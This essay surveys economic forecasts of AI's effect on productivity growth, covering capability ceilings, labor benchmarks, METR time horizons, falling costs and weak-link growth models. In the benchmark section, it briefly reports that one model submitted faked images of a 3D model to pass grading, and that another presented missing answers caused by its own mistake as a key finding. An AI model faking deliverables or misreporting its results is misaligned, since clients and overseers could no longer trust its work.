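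### Totals by kind, author and horizon

Excluded domains are the most common kind of ceiling (nine cases), followed by fixed snapshots (eight), top-scenario limits (five) and one-time gains (two). The total is higher than the number of forecasts, 13, because nine of them have at least two ceilings.

No forecast on the list clearly lacks an AI term. The forecasts most likely to lack one are the general growth outlooks that the selection rules exclude and CBO's projection for the years after 2036.

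Five of the eight snapshots belong to forecasts that use or adapt Acemoglu's formula, so the eight are not independent judgments. The IMF economists kept three of the formula's inputs almost unchanged, at 19.9% for exposure, 23% for the profitable share and 27% for the saving, according to Cunningham. The BIS took its assumed productivity boost from Goldman Sachs and from Baily and colleagues. When several institutions agree that AI's effect will be small, they are therefore partly repeating the same few measurements.

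Four of the five forecasts from international bodies have ceilings, as do six of the eight from academics and policy researchers. Only one of the four government forecasts clearly has a ceiling, but two others are unclear, so the true count may be higher. Each remaining group has two forecasts, one with a ceiling and one without. The Anthropic Institute's forecast uses a ceiling even though it comes from an AI company. It has the largest range of results among the forecasts with ceilings, and its highest result is high despite the ceiling.

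Ceilings are least common in the longest forecasts on this list. They appear in three of the five forecasts that extend no further than about 2030, seven of the nine that cover about ten years, and three of the seven that extend further. One likely reason is that economists who want to study human-level AI choose a horizon long enough to include it. There are so few forecasts that reclassifying one or two would change the pattern.

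A ceiling on AI capability is harder to defend in a long forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite a large 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The researchers put the full automation of labor, which also requires firms to deploy the machines, at 2116. Dynan and colleagues' scenarios run to about 2056 and Arnon's forecast to 2075. A forecaster could accept the 2047 date and still expect people to be working in 2075, but would have to attribute the small effect of AI to slow deployment rather than to limits on what AI can do.

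### Do economists assume no further progress?

Cunningham compared many of the same forecasts in November 2025. In that comparison, most economists predicted 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year, while most AI insiders predicted 3% to 30%. One explanation for the gap is that many economists, in Cunningham's words, "effectively assume no further progress in AI".

Nine of the 14 estimates in Cunningham's list fall between 0.1 and 1.5 points, Acemoglu's is slightly below, and four are higher. The second-highest, 18%, comes from the economists Korinek and Suh, so not all the high estimates come from AI insiders. Half of the 14 use or adapt Acemoglu's method, including one for the European Central Bank, not shown in the table above, that puts the euro area's gain at about 0.3 points a year.

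The table mostly supports Cunningham on the low forecasts. Ten of the 21 forecasts attribute at most 1.5 percentage points of annual productivity growth to AI. Nine of these have some ceiling, and seven hold at least one important input at or near the level of early generative AI. The tenth, McKinsey's, has no ceiling, so a low forecast does not prove that there is one.

Some of the seven calculations assume little further progress in AI, rather than none. Aghion and Bunel let the profitable share rise, Arnon lets the cost saving rise, and Acemoglu and the OECD's economists allow for new software. Even little further progress is a narrow assumption for a ten-year forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats paths from a plateau to rapid acceleration as plausible, and a forecast based on a fixed snapshot of AI capability covers only the plateau.

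Cunningham's phrase is also a poor guide to what economists believe. Those surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect AI in 2030 to be significantly more capable than present systems, yet they predict that GDP, productivity and labor force participation will stay close to their historical trends. They give a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid progress, which they think could raise growth a great deal. Because they expect modest growth despite better AI, their reasons must lie mostly in how the economy responds. The survey shows that a fixed input need not reflect a belief that AI has stopped improving, though it doesn't show that the people who made the low forecasts think the same way as these economists.

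*Miracle or Myth?*, by Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD, compares the assumptions of four studies, none of which includes AI's effect on innovation. At least six of the forecasts in the table above also leave out research. The OECD team's 2025 slides conclude that sustained long-run productivity growth "hinges critically on whether AI will boost innovation".

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that rich countries should stop pursuing economic growth. They say that low estimates of AI's economic effects consider only recent models such as GPT-4, and that AI researchers expect human-level AI while most economists do not. They cite only three studies as examples of low estimates, and they also give slow adoption and saturated demand as reasons for small effects. McKinsey's forecast does not fit their claim about recent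 models, and neither do Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, which are not tied to any particular model.

Optimistic forecasts also assume ceilings. AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025) points out that most of the hopeful forecasts from banks and consulting firms do not assume human-level AI. They treat generative AI as a technology comparable to the steam engine or the internet, which could mean GDP growth of about 3% a year but not 30%. Goldman Sachs' forecast fits this description and has the same two kinds of ceiling as Acemoglu's. Its annual gain is more than twenty times his, although it measures labor productivity instead of TFP.

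## How the fixed inputs have aged

Most forecasts that assumed a fixed level of AI capability took it from studies of AI from 2023 or earlier. Since then, AI has become much better at well-defined digital work, and the price of any given level of capability has fallen sharply, but economists still find only small effects in national statistics. This makes the old forecasts hard to judge, because a forecast can look about right even when its inputs are badly out of date.

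### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete paid work without help. According to The Decoder, the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real projects by 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. The AI receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human graders compare that work with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

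When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent passed 2.5% of the projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites results Anthropic published in November, in which Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. Out of 240 projects, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% would be an increase from 6 accepted projects to 99 in thirteen months.

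Erdil anticipated this pattern in March 2025, before the index existed. He wrote that there was no good test of remote work, and that AI would do so badly on one that a straight-line projection might put success decades or even centuries away. He expected that projection to be wrong, because benchmark scores don't rise in straight lines.

Some of the rise since October 2025 comes from the setup around the models, so it overstates how much the models themselves improved, though an employer would presumably buy the whole setup. In the mid-2026 tests, a second AI agent played a demanding client. It compared the files with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the money ran out, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026). Each agent had 24 hours and up to $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5.

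The 41.3% is the share of freelance projects that AI completed acceptably, which differs from the share of jobs it can do. A freelance project starts with a complete brief and ends with a file, while most employees spend part of their week finding out what somebody wants. Economists also can't use 41.3% as the exposed share in the productivity formula, because a task counts as exposed if AI halves the time it takes, whereas a project passes only if the AI does all of it acceptably. A freelancer might save days by using AI on a project that the AI alone would fail.

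Somebody also has to check the work, and AI is still bad at that. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI graders, the graders overstated the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost threefold, according to 新智元. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, which a grader could notice only by opening the 3D model and inspecting it.

Epoch AI has run a test closer to ordinary office work, using tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for employees. They count that as failure because a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing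 answers as a key finding about those models.

The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reports that none of six models met the employee standard. One of them, Fable 5.2, completes two-fifths of freelance projects but still can't replace an Epoch researcher. The models do best on clearly defined tasks and worst on tasks that require judgment or picking up a house style from examples. But the range of tasks they can handle is growing. Epoch removed one task from the test, making basic charts, because AI now usually gets it right on the first try and the staff have partly automated it.

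The freelance index also shows faster progress than many other tests. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the gain on the index large and important but notes that Fable 5.2 barely beats the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks and scores below it on two that are based on finished work. On Epoch's combined index of AI capabilities, Fable 5.2 scores about 174 and GPT-6 Astra about 169, with overlapping margins of error. A forecaster who updated a model from the freelance results alone would probably overestimate AI progress.

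### Longer software tasks

METR's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. It is based on more than a hundred software tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The table gives values from the newest version of the test, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* listed them in October 2026. METR had last updated those values in May.

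| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% range) | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
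| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

A horizon of 17.4 hours means that the model fails half the tasks of that length, so it is not equivalent to an employee who can work alone for two days. For a firm that needs four successes out of five, the same model's horizon is about three hours (last column). The trend may not hold for other kinds of work. On the Remote Labor Index, projects that take people longer are not reliably harder for AI.

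METR's test is also running out of difficult tasks. METR (2026) explained in March that this has made the results more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and that correcting one modeling mistake lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. The test measures the strongest models very imprecisely, with a range of 5 to 60 hours for Opus 4.6.

METR has since taken a different approach, using internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The finding is directly relevant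 to forecasts that leave out research, although it covers only AI research.

### The case for a plateau

If progress is about to stop, a snapshot of AI's abilities is a sensible input. The most direct statistical argument for this is by Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, who took METR's estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-curve to them:

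task length = γ ÷ (1 + e^−(δ₁ × release date + δ₂))

Here γ is the level at which progress ends, and the two δs set how steep the curve is and when it rises. Growth looks exponential at first, slows after the inflection point and then stops. METR's researchers had tried such a curve and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at June 6, 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

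Ge and colleagues' curve has an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but they chose their curve to minimize that error. METR fits the logarithm of task length, so a doubling from one minute to two counts as much as one from one hour to two. Without logarithms, the fit depends almost entirely on the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they measured the fit on the same data they used to draw the curve. They present the result as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, to show how fragile the forecasts are.

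Newer data count against the simple S-curve. Such a curve is at half its final height at its inflection point, so the horizon should have had less than one doubling left by late 2025. But it grew about 3.5-fold in the five months from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. The 95% ranges of those two estimates overlap slightly, and the OpenAI and Google models in the table, taken alone, look much like a plateau at around six hours. Still, the two newer Claude models are hard to fit to a curve that was flattening in mid-2025.

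Ge and colleagues also propose a second model, which is harder to test:

task length = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes mainly from the size of the model and its training data. Reasoning ability comes from further training, begun with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, that teaches the model to work through problems step by step. Each follows its own S-curve, with an inflection point in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Overall ability is the product of the two, so rapid gains in reasoning can keep overall growth looking exponential after base ability has leveled off.

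This model's forecast departs from METR's only after about July 2026, so the estimates in the table can't show which is more accurate. The limited later evidence suggests there is no plateau yet, since the best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November. But the index is a different test, and slowing growth would take time to show. The model also allows for another breakthrough, which would start a third S-curve and postpone the plateau again. Ge and colleagues say that curve fitting can't establish whether to expect one, and that this is a question for experts on the technology.

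Even if those who predict a plateau in AI capability are right, a plateau in late 2026 would still leave an input from 2023 out of date. It would justify a new estimate, based on agents that complete many freelance projects on their own.

### Cheaper AI and the share of tasks worth automating

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In one much steeper example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

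The early forecasts did not assume that costs would fall this fast. Acemoglu's main calculation holds costs fixed, and the fastest fall that Svanberg and colleagues simulated was 50% a year.

Epoch's estimate covers only the cost of running a model, while Svanberg and colleagues simulated the cost of a whole system, most of which can be engineering. In their bakery example, engineering alone costs far more than the wages saved, so automation would not be worthwhile even if computing were free. The 13-fold fall therefore matters most for AI that a firm can use without modification, such as a chatbot that drafts letters. For AI that engineers must adapt to each customer, how quickly adaptation gets cheaper matters more. Coding agents should lower that cost, but a benchmark price doesn't show by how much.

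The price of a fixed level of ability also differs from the price of the best AI. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 and took 45 minutes per task on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's benchmark. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that many tasks already don't justify the model's price. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic itself recommends the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes. A forecaster who updates the assumed ability to match the newest model should therefore not keep an older model's price.

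A higher success rate can make automation profitable even if the price of an attempt stays the same. The freelance projects were worth $600 on average. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every attempt and clients accepted 15.8% of the results, each accepted project would cost about $950 in computing, more than the freelancer charged. At a success rate of 41.3%, it would cost about $360. Checking the results would add to both figures, and the $150 was only an upper limit. Forecasters who hold the profitable share fixed miss the effect of higher success rates as well as the fall in prices.

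### What has reached the statistics

None of this has made much difference to the economy as a whole. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They describe the effects on employment as small and somewhat mixed. Despite the weak data, they think that large and persistent productivity gains are likely and that most of the transition is still ahead.

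The clearest effect so far comes from building AI rather than using it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated that data center construction had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is modest for such a large investment boom because most of the money goes to imports. Furman considers the evidence for productivity gains debatable and doesn't think the gains are large.

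Two months earlier, in a public discussion with Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, Furman had recalled visiting a leading AI laboratory some years before. Researchers there showed him how capable AI would be by 2026 and told him which jobs would be gone. Furman rolled his eyes at both predictions. According to 赵's Chinese account of the event, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*, he said that AI had more than met the first prediction. But unemployment was 4.1%, close to the lowest on record. US productivity had risen 13% since 2019, and Furman was not sure that AI had contributed even half a percentage point of that.

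Young workers are the main exception. Carollo and colleagues accept that AI is having some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, which fits the 16% relative fall in employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs. A drop that large in one group can leave national figures almost unchanged. If these workers made up 2% of all employment, a 16% fall would remove about 0.3% of jobs, and less if employers hired older people instead. McCrory said unemployment had not risen in jobs such as technical writing, where AI already does the core tasks well, but that workers in those jobs were more likely to worry about losing them.

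It is tempting to read the small effects as a victory for the low forecasts. They are too early a test for that. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of tasks and did or assisted with 10% of the work on them. With labor's share of income at 60% and a saving of 26% where people use AI, the total productivity gain so far would be:

0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.26 = 0.002, or about 0.2%

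A gain of that size, spread over several years, is too small to detect in national statistics. The scenario in which the US economy grows by 15% in a single year before 2030 also starts from those same shares of tasks and work. Current data fit that scenario about as well as they fit Acemoglu's forecast, but they are evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026.

### Anthropic's 1.8 points

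McCrory estimated that current models, used as people use them now, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth, which is much higher than anything in the data. That would compound to a gain of almost 20% over ten years, while Acemoglu's highest estimate of the GDP gain over a decade is 1.56%.

McCrory starts from records of the tasks people do with Claude and how long they take, and infers how much time the AI saves. He then assumes that the savings will spread through the economy over the next ten years and that firms will invest more as their workers become more productive, according to 赵. Leaving the extra investment aside, and taking the 80% saving per task from the Claude-based estimate that Korinek and colleagues cite, AI would have to save that much on about a fifth of all working time:

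1 ÷ (1 − 0.20 × 0.80) = 1.19, or 19% more output per hour

The 80% saving is the input most open to doubt. It is three times the saving that Acemoglu took from experiments, and AI's improvement since 2023 is probably not the only reason. People are likely to bring Claude the tasks it does well. Conversation records also leave out the work users do afterward to check and correct the answers. In Epoch's test, a person would have had to check and correct the answer to every task.

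McCrory's figure is conditional on adoption, so weak productivity data don't refute it. He attributes the gap to the slow spread of technologies and to the money firms first have to spend on reorganizing their data and their work. He said that people use Claude for a quarter of the tasks in about half of US jobs, but that it doesn't do every task in any type of job.

McCrory's estimate also relies on a fixed snapshot of AI, explicitly limited to current models and current use. His result is still more than ten times Acemoglu's, partly because the snapshot is newer and partly because he measures savings more generously.

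### Which inputs still hold

Acemoglu's exposed share, 20%, is now too low for a forecast to the mid-2030s, because the raters who produced it had the language models of 2023 in mind, not agents that carry out whole projects. The profitable share, 23%, is out of date for AI that firms can use with little adaptation, but it may still be about right, or even too high, where each firm has to build its own system.

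The 27% saving per task is harder to replace. It is probably too low for programming, but METR (2026) reported in February that many developers now run several AI agents on different tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task a poor measure of what AI saves. For most other occupations, the 2023 experiments have no obvious successor. An economist who drops the 27% figure has to choose between field experiments with old models and conversation records that probably overstate the savings from new ones.

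Leaving out research has become hard to defend. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics, and METR's findings suggest that AI is already speeding up its own development. Leaving out physical work has held up better. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, more than twice GPT-6 Astra's score in Anthropic's comparison, but controlling a robot in simulation falls far short of running a fleet of robots on building sites.

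The assumptions about adoption have held up best. Acemoglu and Arnon both expected firms to take many years to put AI to full use, and the Federal Reserve's evidence of light use is consistent with this. The effects on employment have been small so far, which also gives little reason to change the assumed labor share of costs.

A forecast can survive an outdated input because other inputs may be wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose the true exposed share is 40%, twice what Acemoglu assumed, but that firms end up using AI on only 11.5% of that work instead of 23%. Then:

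0.40 × 0.115 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

The result matches his exactly, even though two of the four inputs are wrong by a factor of two. It would still be a poor guide to policy, because a government using it to estimate the effect of faster adoption would get a figure half the correct size.

The size of the error also depends on the year, because underestimating AI's abilities makes little difference to output while adoption is low. A forecast built on old inputs can therefore look accurate for years before it fails.

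## Why very capable AI might still raise growth slowly

Some economists accept that AI will become extremely capable but still expect it to add only a few percentage points to annual growth. If they are right, correcting an outdated assumption about AI's abilities may not change a growth forecast much. Their main argument is that an economy needs many kinds of work at once, so the work AI can't do limits the gain from the work it can. Benjamin Jones wrote, in a review quoted in Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, that the better technologies get, "the more we are left struggling with what those technologies don't do."

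### Weak links in numbers

Economists usually represent weak links with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (∑ aᵢ × yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, yᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines complete, aᵢ is the task's importance and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term in the sum shrinks toward zero as the amount completed grows without limit. The scarce tasks then determine output. For example, a computer can invert a matrix (a table of numbers) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

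Suppose that AI makes a share s of equally important tasks free, and that the people who did them spread out evenly over the remaining tasks. Output rises because the free tasks no longer hold it back, and again because each remaining task gets more labor. The combined effect is to multiply output by:

(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With σ at 0.5, the exponent is −2, so automating half the tasks multiplies output by 0.5⁻² = 4, and automating 90% multiplies it by 0.1⁻² = 100. The table also shows the results for a lower σ and for the case where displaced workers can't move to other tasks.

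| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers can't move | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers can't move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4× | 2× | 2.7× | 1.3× |
| 90% | 100× | 10× | 27× | 2.7× |
| 99% | 10,000× | 100× | 720× | 7.2× |

This calculation leaves out capital, time and adoption. AI needs chips and electricity, and people who move into nursing or construction need equipment and buildings. The formula gives the same multiple whether the change takes five years or fifty, and it assumes that every firm uses AI wherever AI works. The large multiples are therefore upper limits on how much a real economy would grow soon.

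Even with weak links, a forecaster has to estimate how far automation will go, because output depends heavily on it. In the table's column for σ = 0.5 with workers moving, someone who assumes that AI will reach half of all tasks, when it will reach 90%, underestimates output by a factor of 25.

### Seventy years of automation

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, models AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old. Charles Jones of Stanford later measured that process with Tonetti. Their paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), estimates how much of US growth since 1950 came from machines taking over tasks.

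No statistical agency records which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti therefore had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry, all of which people could do in principle, and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. For US private business as a whole, the estimated automated share was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. They call this estimation their "heroic measurement". They combined the estimates with official data on productivity and on the incomes of labor and capital, and assumed that firms tend to automate first the tasks on which labor is most expensive.

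They found that automating a task saves nothing at first, because a firm switches when the worker and the machine cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. Across private business, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if firms had never used machines for more tasks than they did in 1950, while the machines improved at their actual rates. At least 87% of TFP growth from then to 2023 would not have occurred. This is a reason for caution about fixed exposure scores. A forecaster in 1950 who correctly predicted how much machines would improve at their existing tasks, but kept the list of tasks fixed, would have missed most of the next seventy years' growth.

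However, the result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation proceeded at half the speed ChatGPT estimated, the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the paper gives no figure for the lost growth.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based mainly on a review of studies of how easily capital replaces labor. They also note that the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Computing became so cheap that its share of income shrank, as one would expect if σ is below 1. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) relays Charles Jones's similar observation that the economy kept growing at about 2% a year while computing power rose roughly 100-million-fold.

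### One model, two very different futures

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. Using the weak-link function, Jones and Tonetti calculate that making software unlimited and free would raise GDP by 2% if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. If AI made all cognitive labor unlimited and free, which they put at a third of GDP, GDP would rise by less than a fifth.

That last figure assumes that the displaced workers add nothing elsewhere. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labor there, the gain would be about 48%, with the same σ and no extra capital.

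For longer projections, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run the model at two speeds:

- If machines improve as they have in private business overall, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed constant.
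- If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

Both versions use a σ of 0.3, so weak links alone can't explain why growth is slow in one and fast in the other. The difference comes from how quickly machines improve, which is an assumption about capability. The slow version assumes AI is about as useful as the average machine since 1950. A budget office makes a similar assumption when it extends past productivity growth without a separate input for AI.

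Jones's paper is preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites 13% growth by 2040 for the paper's fastest scenario, which is higher than in the March version. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because automation could come earlier than Jones considers.

Four numbers largely determine whether growth settles down or explodes:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement in people's work + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ GDP growth

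Growth eventually settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1, and explodes if it is above 1. In the slow version, people improve by 0.5% a year, a number the economists chose by judgment, and machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year:

(0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3 = 0.98

With the computer industry's automation rate of about 4%, Φ is 2.1. Changing σ to 0.5 in the slow version would also raise Φ, to 1.3, if the other inputs stayed the same. The slow version's reassuring projection is therefore close to the tipping point. Even with the more exact value of 0.95 that Jones and Tonetti report, growth would eventually reach 19% a year, although that would take far longer than any government plans for.

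Charles Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth can't accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. But he also coauthored the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. In the most extreme one, growth reaches 15% a year once AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. According to Huxiu's Chinese translation of his article, he finished it before Anthropic approached him, and he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since June 30, 2026.

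### Five conditions for double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, and cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Yet they consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline, but stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast.

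They advise readers to think about how rich a country will be before thinking about its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. One that grows tenfold in 15 years grows by 16.6% a year, and at that rate it would grow a hundredfold in 30. This is a useful check on careless predictions, but people's sense of what is plausible comes from living with growth of about 2%, so that sense is weak evidence about an economy full of capable machines.

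Moll and Imas accept that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth. If capital can replace labor, a shortage of workers no longer limits output. They argue that this would happen in practice only if five conditions all held:

- *AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.* Fast progress in programming is not enough if hospitals and building sites change slowly.
- *People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.* Moll and Imas expect some spending to go to messy jobs, services that people value for the human relationship, and goods that need scarce physical inputs. If AI makes films nearly free and people spend the savings on restaurant meals and houses with a view, restaurants and land come to dominate the economy.
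- *Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.* Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, recounts the writer Martin Ford's argument that the workers who lose their incomes are also the customers. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, adds that automation on a large scale raises investment's share of output. The consumer market then shrinks, which could leave AI developers with too little return on innovation.
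- *AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.* Weak links make such attacks more damaging. Jones gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system.
- *AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.* Here too, physical work may be the bottleneck. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports estimates by Benjamin Jones and colleagues of what would happen if AI did all the nonphysical work in research. Output would rise up to 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology.

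The five conditions for very rapid growth are not equally necessary. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% in a single year although automated research has raised the stock of ideas by only 0.6%. Sustaining such growth for decades may require explosive technological progress, but an economy could grow at double-digit rates for a year or two without it by installing a great deal of capital.

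Some of these conditions also depend on AI's abilities. Better AI would make it easier to automate messy jobs and research, although it would not create more land or make people prefer the company of robots to that of other people. Better AI could also make cyberattacks worse. Moll and Imas add that GDP may not include some of AI's benefits, which matters to a treasury because it can't easily tax benefits that never appear as income.

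Moll has bet $40,000 on this view against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill wins if US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year by the end of 2033. At these stakes, the bet pays on average for anyone who puts the chance of such growth below 20%, so it doesn't show how unlikely Moll thinks it is. Moll would also win if growth reached 12%, even though that would contradict the essay.

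Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders expect so much more growth because they generalize from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may differ less in their views on AI than in the beliefs they start from.

Only AI insiders would consider a baseline of 4% to 5% annual growth low. It is more than twice the 2% or so that most official forecasters expect for the United States. After 15 years at 4.5%, an economy would be about 44% larger than after 15 years at 2%. So even economists who reject explosive growth give governments a reason to prepare for much more than the Congressional Budget Office's extra tenth of a percentage point.

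### Two thresholds: competence and coordination

Imas has also proposed an explanation for why AI's abilities have risen so fast while the economy has hardly changed. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay published by Google DeepMind's institute in late October, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that researchers have been testing the wrong thing, because most benchmarks test one AI agent working alone. Companies do most of the economy's work, and they succeed by combining people who are good at different things.

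Researchers tested 100 people in six areas, including mathematics, verbal reasoning and economics. 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026) reports that a person's score in one area barely predicted their score in another. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs.

Imas and colleagues therefore distinguish two thresholds. AI crosses the competence threshold when it is good enough at individual skills, such as programming or mathematics. It crosses the coordination threshold when many agents can work together well enough to run a large organization. According to a summary in EconoTimes, gains in competence may gradually change wages, prices and who does which work, without much effect on industry structure. Crossing the coordination threshold could change employment and market concentration abruptly.

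The reason is the limit on firm size. Many economists, following Ronald Coase, think a firm stops growing when organizing one more activity costs more than buying it from another company. In the DeepMind model, an all-AI firm works best with only about seven copies of the AI. If agents became much better at cooperating, that limit could disappear, and one AI firm might take over a whole market.

Imas expects the effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment. In the model, experts' pay falls once AI matches the average person, even if there are no layoffs. According to 新智元, the best-paid people are eventually the coordinators, who score lowest on individual skills.

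This argument supports modest forecasts only until AI reaches the coordination threshold. Coordination is itself an AI capability, so a forecaster who assumes that AI agents will always work as individual assistants is assuming a limit on capability, even if each assistant is highly capable. According to Imas, most benchmarks don't track coordination yet, so nobody can say with much confidence how far away the threshold is.

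### Innovation aimed at the bottlenecks

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts Jones and Tonetti's account of the past but argues that their model contains little specific to AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves work on all tasks according to fixed rules. Coey instead expects companies to aim their research at whatever is holding output back.

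Firms have a strong incentive to remove bottlenecks. If two tasks each take half of a firm's budget, making one of them 10% cheaper saves 5% of total costs. Once AI has made the other task free, the same improvement saves 10%. But companies have always had this incentive, and the automation rates that Jones and Tonetti measured already reflect it. For directed innovation to speed up growth beyond their projections, AI would have to make bottlenecks easier to remove than they were in the past. That is plausible for paperwork that only people can do today, but less so for a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

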